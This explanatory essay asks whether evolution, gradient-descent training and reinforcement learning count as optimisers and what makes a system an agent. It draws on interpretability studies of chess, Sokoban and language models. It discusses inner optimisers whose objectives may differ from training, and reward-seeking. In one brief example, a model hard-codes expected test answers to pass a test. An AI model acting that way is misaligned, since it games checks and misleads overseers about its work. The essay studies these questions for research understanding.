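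Frank's 2025 paper goes further and puts natural selection, Bayesian updating and many algorithms for training machines into one equation:

$$\Delta \bar{\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

Here $\bar{\theta}$ contains the average traits of a population, or the settings of a program. The "force" $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance, so it gives the direction of improvement. The "metric" $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far the force moves the system in each direction. The "bias" $\mathbf{b}$ includes changes from other causes, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise.

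In natural selection, the metric measures how much the traits vary. For the plants, relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra centimetre, and the variance in height is 25 square centimetres, so selection raises the average height by 2.5 cm, as before. If all the plants were the same height, the variance would be zero and selection would have no effect, however useful it was to be tall. Flint's gradient descent fits the same equation, with the step size as a fixed metric.

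This is a helpful way to compare methods, and Frank says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. The bias term can represent any systematic change that the force leaves out, even one that makes performance worse. The equation therefore doesn't help us decide whether evolution is an optimiser. It does show that if we call gradient descent an optimiser, we can't deny that natural selection is one just because of the form of a single step.

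### Slow, aimless or only a selection effect

In essays from 2007, Yudkowsky described evolution as a real optimiser, but a slow one with no foresight. By standard approximations of the kind he had in mind, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, because the first few carriers may easily die by accident. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that does spread takes about 770 generations, or some 19,000 years in humans, though many genes can spread at once. The lack of foresight is the ab and AB problem again, since selection can't favour a change that lowers fitness now, even if it would allow a gain later.

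One forum writer objected that evolution's target depends on what is evolving. In the writer's analogy, a ball rolling down a hillside gets lower at every moment, so it can't return to where it was. But a ball in an artificial river that runs in a loop always seems to be going downstream and still comes back to its starting place, which no map of heights could represent. The writer gave side-blotched lizards as an example of evolution going round in a loop.

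A critic replied with the example of a program that learns a board game by playing against itself. Its opponent changes at every step, so the best way to play changes too, but the goal is always checkmate. Similarly, one could say that evolution's objective is always reproduction, and only the traits that achieve it change. The writer conceded much of this and found only one difference. The program stores the rules for checkmate, and somebody could edit them, while nothing in nature stores the rules for fitness.

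The reply shows that a changing target doesn't by itself disqualify an optimiser, but it seems less convincing for the lizards. "Leave more offspring than the others" is a fixed instruction, but not every lizard can succeed at it at once, and following it doesn't make the population better by any fixed standard. We might still call evolution an optimiser in the limited sense that it improves each type's position relative to its current rivals, even if it doesn't preserve gains over earlier ones.

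A more radical forum argument is that evolution doesn't optimise at all, because it is only selection bias. Some arrangements of molecules get copied and others don't, and we see the ones that did. On this view, calling this a process suggests that something is doing the selecting. A further claim is that we can't say which species has won. There are more chickens than people and far more ants than either, but the ants belong to thousands of species.

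*Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* offers a more careful version of the first part. It treats evolution as a series of births and deaths in which the current state determines what happens next, with no fitness function driving it. We can define a type's fitness as its birth rate minus its death rate, but this summarises the rates at that moment, and it can change.

All this is also true of a chess program at the level of its circuits. One reader replied that physics contains only particles and fields, so if this were a good reason to deny that evolution optimises, it would be a good reason to deny that anything does. Another noted that every word we use is part of our description of the world, so pointing this out about "process" proves little.

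Selection bias is part of how evolution works, but as an explanation it also leaves out inheritance, which makes evolution effective by letting the results of selection add up. The survivors of one generation are the parents of the next, so new variants start from what has already worked. Evolution is therefore more like turning over twenty coins one by one and keeping the heads than like throwing all twenty afresh each time.

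### What the definitions imply

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on a default, which was hard to find for the courier. For evolution, a fairly natural default is the same population without any differences in fitness. The mix then changes only by chance, and a type that starts at 1 per cent of the population has a 1 per cent chance of eventually taking over. If we rank outcomes by the share of the fitter bacteria, their takeover scores $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits. A takeover by the descendants of a single mutant in a population of 100,000 would score 16.6 bits.

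The score still depends on the ranking. If we rank outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma by mean fitness, a population of defectors is the worst outcome and scores zero. If we rank them by the number of defectors, the same population gets the highest possible score, but we need a reason for choosing that ranking other than already knowing the result. "More of whichever type is now fittest" is a reasonable candidate, since it is short and we can state it beforehand. By this measure, evolution optimises for the success of particular types over periods when their order of fitness doesn't change.

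Flint's definition requires no such reason. Under it, the dish of bacteria is an optimising system. Its target set is every mix in which nearly all the bacteria are of the fitter type, and its basin of attraction is every mix with a reasonable number of that type. It recovers even if somebody kills nine in ten. The population in the prisoner's dilemma is also an optimising system, with universal defection as its target. If we add some cooperators, they disappear again. The fall in mean fitness is irrelevant because Flint doesn't require the target to be good for anyone.

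The lizards are a less clear case. Their target set could be the cycle itself, but only if the population returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, rather than continuing on a new one, as a satellite does when it is pushed into a different orbit.

On a fixed landscape, the natural target is the set of peaks, which may be large. If fitness is random and there are twenty genes with two versions each, every genotype has twenty neighbours and a one in 21 chance of being fitter than all of them, so about 50,000 of the million or so genotypes are peaks. A small target is even harder to name for the whole history of life. A reader of Flint's essay suggested "living things in roughly stable numbers", but pointed out that there are many ways to reach this and none need involve intelligence. New species also keep upsetting the balance. Flint's definition gives a clear answer for one population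 under steady conditions, but probably none for life as a whole.

Evolution has features of both selection and control, as Demski distinguishes them. He calls it selection because it compares existing variants and keeps the more successful ones. But it resembles control in that its tests are the organisms' actual lives. It can't bring back an extinct type to try it again, and each test can change the conditions for the next, as happens when the defectors spread. Evolution is closest to selection over periods short enough for these effects to be small. Over any period, it is what Wentworth calls search in the territory, because nothing in a population predicts a mutation's effects before it occurs.

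Hubinger's definition is the only one that seems to exclude evolution altogether, because it requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. Nothing in the dish stores the numbers 1.1 and 1.0 and compares them. Yet Hubinger and his colleagues use evolution as an example of an optimiser. The forum writer who compared evolution to a river took this as a sign that the definition was faulty.

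The critic guessed that the original condition was only meant to rule out objectives that people invent afterwards. A weaker condition would do this by requiring only that we can work out the objective by inspecting the mechanism, without running it. The critic's example was a single line of code that replaces a number $y$ with $y(1.5 - xy^2/2)$. With $x = 4$ and a starting value of 0.3, it gives 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, approaching 0.5. The line is a standard method for finding $1/\sqrt{x}$, but it never calculates how far $y$ is from the answer.

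The bacteria would pass this weaker test. Before mixing the two types, we could measure how quickly a single cell of each divides and learn which would do better in the dish. Studying the male lizards' behaviour in detail could show us which colour would spread next, but it couldn't give us a ranking of the colours, because they have no ranking.

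## Whether learning is an optimiser and whether it produces one

A search produced the delivery firm's printed table of routes, but the table itself doesn't search. Machine learning raises the same two questions. Does training, the process that produces chess programs and language models, optimise anything? Do the resulting systems search for good outcomes themselves? As with the table, the answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second.

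### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. A training program runs the network on some examples and combines its errors into a single number, the loss. This is the objective, and lower is better. The program then works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Flint's program found the square root of two by the same method, gradient descent. One step is

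$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\nabla L(w)$ is the slope of the loss for each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose, for example, that a network with two weights multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should return 1 when the input is 1. The loss is $(ab - 1)^2$. If we start with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.6$ and use a step size of 0.05, the loss starts at 0.04 and falls towards zero with every step, and the weights settle near 1.97 and 0.51.

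The training program is an optimiser by most of the definitions so far. If somebody changes a weight halfway through training, later steps correct the error, as Flint requires. The program also contains an explicit objective, as Hubinger requires. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov and Wentworth both count gradient descent as a search, although they define the word differently. Wentworth points out that it does almost none of its work by directly evaluating consequences. It uses slopes to choose where to go next, so unlike evolution, it doesn't need a population of rivals.

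### When the loss goes up

If we train the same network with a step size of 0.3, the loss rises for the first five steps, from 0.04 to 0.09, 0.18, 0.39, 0.46 and 0.67. It then drops to 0.15 and soon approaches zero, with the weights near 1.45 and 0.69. Someone who saw only the first five steps might conclude that the program was maximising the loss.

This happens because the steps overshoot. The sharpness of the loss is how quickly its slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). If the sharpness is $S$ and the step size is $\eta$, each step multiplies a small error in that direction by $1 - \eta S$, so errors grow when $S$ is greater than $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.3, this threshold is 6.7. The sharpness of our network at a solution is $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 8.5 at the nearby solution $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$, but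 only 5.1 at the solution the program reaches.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes the same threshold in experiments on real networks. With a step size of 0.01, for example, the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness crossed the threshold, it stopped rising and training continued. The loss did not grow without limit, as one might have expected, nor did the weights jump to a flatter region and stay there. When the experimenters reduced the step size, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

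On this account, gradient descent acts as if it were minimising the loss under a constraint on sharpness. The constraint resembles the weak bridge on the courier's ring road, except that it is a side effect of the step size and nobody wrote it down.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behaviour. The loss oscillates but converges in the long run, and they explained mathematically why the final sharpness is just below the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a smooth path, the "central flow", that follows the average of the oscillating one. In experiments, central flows accurately predicted the long-term course of training, but they are practical to calculate only for small networks and small datasets, and they become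 less accurate as the step size grows.

Training can still be an optimiser, but all this affects how we can test for one. If we require an optimiser to move up a ranking, we have to specify over what period, because a system can move down for a while and still end up near the top.

### Equal losses, different networks

The loss also doesn't determine which network training will produce. Our small network has a loss of zero with weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or 10 and 0.1. Which of these we get depends on the starting weights and the step size.

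For the little network this makes no difference, since all its solutions give the same output for every input. Large networks with the same loss on their training examples can behave quite differently on new ones. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* constructs a simple classification problem on which gradient descent classifies every new example correctly, but three popular methods that adjust the step size during training do not. We can therefore know exactly which loss a program minimised without knowing what the resulting network will do in a new situation.

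### The dispute over reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy so that it gets more reward in future. Textbooks often describe the agent's aim as maximising reward, but Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues that trained agents generally do not optimise reward.

Take a policy that chooses between two slot machines, of which only the left one pays, at 1 point a play. REINFORCE, a simple training method, changes the policy's weights after each play by

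$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(\text{action}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi(\text{action})$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. Suppose the policy has one weight, starts by picking left half the time, and has a step size of 1. After one win the probability of left rises to 0.62, and after a second to 0.71. Reward determines how much the weight changes, but nothing in the finished policy refers to reward. It just picks left.

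In Turner's example, a machine learns to put away rubbish because a person presses a reward button each time it does so. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish ending up in the bin. If the machine later finds out what the button does, it won't necessarily seize it, because pressing it repeatedly would train the machine to press the button instead of putting away rubbish. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

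Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. This is another case of the problem of equal losses. If the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

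The replies in *When is reward ever the optimization target* include some clear cases of systems that optimise reward. One is a language model that writes several answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Another is AlphaZero, which picks moves by searching for those that lead to a win. These cases don't refute Turner's claim, because he restricted it to "model-free policy-gradient" methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment.

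The longest reply argues that the claim fails even for those methods. It compares two networks that play the slot machines. The first has no inputs and learns to pick left. If somebody then stops training and swaps the machines, it keeps picking left forever. The second has a memory, can see its past rewards, and trains the same way through many swaps. If somebody then freezes its weights and swaps the machines again, it picks the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches.

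Five failures can be the right number to wait for before changing machines. Suppose the good machine pays half the time, the other never pays, and there was a 1 in 25 chance that somebody had just swapped them. Each failure doubles the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 24. After four failures they are 16 to 24, and after five they are 32 to 24, so changing machines is now better. On this account, the simple training method has produced a policy that models the machines and uses that model to get reward.

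The example refutes the inference from "the training method has no model and no goal" to "the trained system has neither". It is weaker evidence that the second network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the game has no task apart from getting reward, so we can't offer the network one without the other. According to the same reply, a one-line rule that changes machines when recent rewards are too low could replace the network and use far less computation. If the rule's behaviour matches the network's, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the network does anything like the calculation above.

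Another contributor, who has studied the neuroscience of decisions, thinks that sufficiently capable agents that predict outcomes will optimise reward, and that humans do this badly. But the contributor also points out that people sacrifice their lives for others, and that most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. Both observations fit Turner's view that people come to value the things that brought them reward.

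Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins. He had argued that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking by itself. He also distinguishes reward-seeking from what people usually call reward hacking. For example, a model that writes the expected answers to a test straight into its code has found an unintended way to pass, but it may not be seeking reward.

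Much of the dispute comes from using "the agent" for both the training program and the policy it produces. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent acts to bring about from the metric that measures its success. For example, a courier tries to reach the depot, while the firm's bonus scheme gradually changes the courier's habits. Once an agent's training has stopped, it still chooses actions but no longer learns from the metric, whereas people keep doing both. Reinforcement learning optimises reward in the sense that it adjusts policies to get more of it. What a particular policy pursues is a separate question, and the answer may vary between policies.

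### Arguments for and against learned search

Hubinger and his colleagues call the training process the base optimiser, to distinguish it from any learned optimiser it produces. The two can have different objectives, which was their main worry.

They also gave a reason to expect training to produce learned optimisers. Difficult tasks require complicated behaviour, but training tends to favour simple programs. A search procedure can be a simple program that produces complicated behaviour, much as a route planner can replace a table of 2,450 routes.

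Vendrov replies that a short program can take a very long time to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Programmers often accept some waste of this kind because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent works with a network of fixed size, which has to produce its answer in, say, fifty consecutive steps of calculation. Any steps the network uses for search can't be used for anything else, and training doesn't reward it for having a short description. Vendrov therefore thinks a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" is more likely than a search.

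He lists exceptions to his own argument. A task with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes, may have no shortcut that beats searching. The argument also applies only to search, so training might still produce controllers that act like goal-directed thermostats.

One reader defended the original argument by suggesting that simple behaviours correspond to more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov thought this needed further assumptions. For instance, if a network is one large square grid of numbers, there is usually no shorter description of its behaviour than the grid itself. Wentworth replied that some heuristics are useful for almost any problem, and that search can use itself to solve parts of a problem. A network could then search without listing huge numbers of options.

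The arguments on both sides depend on what training favours in practice, which is hard to work out from first principles. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Vendrov was unsure whether the network inside AlphaZero searches at all when it chooses moves by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the corresponding network in Leela Chess Zero, a similar program. This network learned from the results of searches, so it is an example of amortised optimisation. Its 15 layers process the position one after another, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board.

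Jenner and his colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. They then used activation patching, copying some of the network's internal values from a run on a slightly altered board, where a different move is best, into a run on the original puzzle. If copying the values for one square changes the network's choice of move, those values mattered.

The squares that mattered included the one where the player's second move would land. In puzzles solved by a move, the opponent's reply and a second move, patching that square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching each puzzle's most influential square among those with no special role reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower the same probability to 37 per cent.

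They also found a route for this information, a component of the network that often passes information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Deleting this connection, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, took 50 per cent down to 18 or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe, a small program that they trained to read the network's internal values, named the second move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random weights, so the first probe was mostly reading information that the trained network had computed.

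This is good evidence that the network represents later moves and uses them to choose its next move. However, Jenner and his colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, and they reserve the word "search" for such comparisons. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

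A network can represent a good continuation without playing it, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles the middle layers had the right move but the final output was wrong. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that met the same criteria and that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate.

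The look-ahead was still working in these positions, according to the same tests Jenner and his colleagues used. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly played quiet moves instead. When Sandmann and his colleagues altered the network's internal values to counteract a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

The network also has a second output, which estimates each player's chances in a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and kept the higher-rated one would almost always have been right. So even if the network considers several lines, its final choice can't depend only on such a comparison.

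### Plans for pushing boxes

The puzzle game Sokoban is closer to Vendrov's exception for random mazes. The player pushes boxes around walls onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by a model-free method. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

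They first trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Joined together, these readings look like routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes matched its later actions more closely, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

To test whether these plans cause the agent's behaviour, Bush and his colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal values to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

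These results show clearly that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is less direct and comes mostly from examples. In one, the agent starts to plan an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how an agent of the same design builds its routes. Particular sets of internal values, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The planning works roughly as follows:

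- The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- When a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can grow.
- If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

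When Taufeeque and his colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing 37 of them at random reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. The researchers also used their account to improve the agent, which had trained only on boards 10 squares wide. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, it solved a level 40 squares wide.

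This Sokoban network is probably the best case so far for a learned optimiser. It generates several partial routes, drops those that fail and keeps one of the rest. Model-free training was enough to produce this behaviour. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective, as Hubinger's definition requires. It represents the targets, but the choice between routes depends on the strength of some internal values, which is not much like comparing travel times. Other Sokoban agents may work differently, although Taufeeque and his colleagues found the same structures in four more separately trained networks.

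### Rhymes and written reasoning

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it isn't obvious that they represent anything further ahead. Rhyme is a convenient test because a model could choose the rhyming word in advance or write most of the line before looking for one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. In Anthropic's example, Claude writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "starving rabbit". As a reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of that work, put it, Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with" and then finds a sentence that leads there.

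This result doesn't seem to hold for language models in general. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest models of all three families, a probe at the line break between a couplet's two lines predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the next token. To test whether the models rely on this information, they used activation patching, replacing the internal values at the line break with values from a couplet with a different rhyme.

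Only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break. After patching at the most effective layer, it used the other prompt's rhyme 63 per cent of the time. The margin of error is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching at the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line had a large one. These models seem to go back to that word when they produce the rhyme. They still write rhyming couplets, so neither a good couplet nor a successful probe is evidence that a model planned its rhyme.

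Even for Gemma, the test counts any word with the other rhyme as a success. The model might therefore carry forward only the sound, not a particular word. To show that it searches, we would also need evidence that it considers several endings and picks one by some objective.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier to see whether they compare options. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned such reasoning about the board game four-in-a-row into trees of the moves considered. The paper found that the models searched less deeply than people, and that a model's performance depended more on how many alternatives it considered than on how far ahead it looked. The models did write out some long sequences of moves but made little use of them when choosing, much as the chess network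 failed to act on the puzzle solutions it had worked out and then forgotten.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach depth-first search to a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then goes back to the last junction and tries another. With $k$ layers, the network in the proof can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. This weakens Vendrov's worry that a fixed number of layers leaves too little room for search. But the proof assumes carefully chosen training examples with the intermediate steps written out, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such a search.

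### Evolution and training

People often use evolution to predict what training will produce. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it tests what counts, such as survival or bankruptcy. The inner loop learns quickly from more detailed feedback, but may learn the wrong thing. A firm whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt can't tell which of its millions of decisions were mistakes. The outer loop can slowly favour good decisions, but only by comparing many firms, and its effects last only if successful firms can copy themselves, which real firms do badly.

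In humans, evolution is the outer loop and the brain's learning is the inner one. Evolution "plays no role at 'runtime'", as Gwern puts it, because it can't correct a person's decisions during their lifetime. The second slot-machine network has the same structure. Training takes many games and swaps, but the finished network adapts to a new swap after about five plays.

Both sides of the reward dispute appeal to evolution. Turner points out that evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is fitness. The long reply to him points out that evolution produced people who plan, even though it can't plan itself. These observations are compatible, and together they suggest that a process without foresight can produce an optimiser, whose objective may differ from the one that shaped it.

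Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects to comparing training with evolution. He argues that learning within a lifetime is a closer match. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour, much as experience adjusts the connections in a brain, while evolution acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning process. If he is right, we can infer little about what a network will pursue from the fact that people don't pursue fitness. Studying how people come to value the things that bring them reward would be more useful.

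The sizes of the genome and the brain support him. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the strength of each one. Vendrov similarly argues that because so much has to fit into the genome, evolution favours compact descriptions, and a learning or searching brain is a compact way to get complicated behaviour. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, so the existence of human planners is weaker evidence that training will produce planners too.

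The slot-machine network is a good reply to Pope because its training plays the part of evolution, setting up a process that keeps learning after the weights are fixed. Language models can do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Pope's comparison seems better for a network that only applies what it learned in training. The more a system learns after its weights are fixed, the more its training resembles evolution, because somebody would have to restart training to correct what the system learned later.

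## What an optimiser needs to be an agent

A ball that rolls into a valley is an optimising system by Flint's definition, but hardly anybody would call it an agent. We expect an agent to do something more, such as pursue a goal or choose between options. There are several proposals for what this extra ingredient is, and five cases will help us compare them:

- a tree, which grows towards the light;
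- a thermostat, which switches on a heater when the room is below 20 degrees;
- a bacterium, *E. coli*, which swims towards some chemicals and away from others;
- a chess program that searches through possible moves;
- a giant lookup table that lists, for every chess position, the move this program would make.

Nobody could build the table, because chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions. But it would play exactly as the program does, so no test based only on behaviour could tell them apart.

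### Feedback from consequences

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint suggests that an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on its own consequences, in a way that brings about some target in many different environments. A car that steers away from nearby vehicles meets this definition, but one that follows a fixed list of turns does not, because it would make the same turns even if a lorry were in the way.

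All five of our cases seem to pass too. The thermostat responds to the warming that its own heater causes. *E. coli* swims straight for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so the result of each swim affects how long the swim lasts. The tree grows less on a side where something blocks the light. The lookup table responds to positions that its own earlier moves helped to create.

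Flint defines a narrower category by adding a second level of feedback. Many self-driving cars search through possible plans, simulate each one and then carry out the best. This search gradually arrives at a workable plan, and it runs inside the larger feedback loop between the car and the road. Of our five cases, only the chess program clearly has both levels. But Flint warns against dismissing systems that lack the second. As far as anyone knows, a tree runs no internal search, yet he thinks it adapts to its surroundings better than any machine people have built.

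Self-driving cars usually separate perception from planning. They first choose the best guess about where the other vehicles are, then the best plan given that guess. With 1,000 guesses and 1,000 plans, this takes 2,000 evaluations, whereas searching every combination would take a million. On Flint's account, beliefs are a by-product of this separation, since they are what perception passes on to planning. This may be why it is more natural to say that a car believes there is a lorry ahead than that a tree believes anything.

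### Two meanings of deliberation

Another proposal divides a decision into three steps: proposing candidates, promoting some over others by a criterion, and turning the result into action. A process that only ever has one candidate counts as reaction rather than deliberation. Without this condition, a rock would count as deliberating, with "do what a rock does" as its only candidate. Under this proposal, the chess program deliberates, but the thermostat and the lookup table only react.

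A system can deliberate without settling on a single candidate. Natural selection, for instance, only makes some types more common and others rarer. A tree that puts more growth into some buds than others might be deliberating too, so this test is less strict than it first appears.

Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, uses "deliberation" in a quite different sense. In his view, an organism deliberates when its goals compete and natural selection has not already settled which one wins. A feeding gazelle that sees a lion approaching has to weigh food against safety, and the answer depends on how hungry it is, how fast it can run and whether its young are nearby. Desmond contrasts a judge who weighs everything about a case with one who reduces the sentence by 25 per cent if the case meets three criteria and by 30 per cent if it meets four. The second judge only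 calculates, since whoever wrote the rules did the real deliberating.

By this standard the chess program is not an agent, because its programmers decided how it should score positions and choose between them. The bacterium is harder to classify. One type of receptor draws *E. coli* towards the amino acid serine but drives it away from leucine, another amino acid. A second type draws it towards aspartate but drives it away from some metal ions. When these signals conflict, the bacterium sometimes pauses. Desmond doesn't decide whether the bacterium itself ends the pause or whether natural selection fixed the outcome in advance. He suggests finding out whether the arrangement of receptors is inherited or peculiar to each cell.

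The difficulty with Desmond's account is that a process seems to stop being deliberation once we know its rule. He accepts that if an organism's behaviour followed a rule a computer could run, there would be little reason to call it an agent. But if a computer could in principle simulate the brains of gazelles and judges, then neither gazelles nor judges would be agents. It seems better to count some calculations as deliberation.

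### An easily changed target

The chess program is easier to retarget than the table. If we reverse the sign of the program's scores, it will search for losing moves. To get the same result from the table, we would have to replace a vast number of entries one by one.

The thermostat is the easiest of the five to retarget, since we only have to turn a dial. The tree is hard to retarget, and the bacterium is in between, because a different receptor could change which chemicals attract it but wouldn't let us give it any target we liked. An easily changed target is a good sign that a system stores its target in one place, but only weak evidence that the system chooses how to reach it.

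### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question from the point of view of an observer predicting what something will do. The observer can predict from physics, or can treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the second strategy the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The paper adds the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo. This network can choose strong moves without any search. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of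 the network than a mechanical one, which is mostly a huge list of weights.

By the same reasoning, our lookup table is an agent, because "it wants to win at chess" is a much shorter description than a list of its $10^{40}$ entries. That result is reasonable for someone playing against the table, but an engineer who wants to know what is inside the machine learns nothing from it.

Orseau and his co-authors turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" description says which output follows each input. An "agent" description names an objective and says that the system usually takes the best action for it. If an observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

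$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

The paper's example is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specifies a move for each of 24 combinations of the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent description names a balloon as the triangle's goal. Suppose the triangle is already moving up and goes ten more squares straight to the red balloon, while the other balloons lie in different directions. The paper's formulas give $M_g = 1/44$ for the agent descriptions and $M_d = 1/286$ for the device descriptions, so the triangle is an agent with a probability of about 87 per cent. If it instead kept following the walls around the room,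 it would soon look like a device.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions we allow. If devices include every possible computer program, weighted by length, then one of them consists of a planner and an objective, so describing the system as an agent saves at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then everything may look like an agent, because the planner's running time is not penalised in agent descriptions. To correct this, they suggest doubling the length penalty for objectives. This may work, but it would be odd for a thermostat's status as an agent to depend on such an adjustment.

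### If its actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's test is based only on what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their actions had different effects.

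Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If we now put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that still tries to go right gets it only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change, for instance over many trials, will try to go left. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would behave the same way in the original set-up, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to the change.

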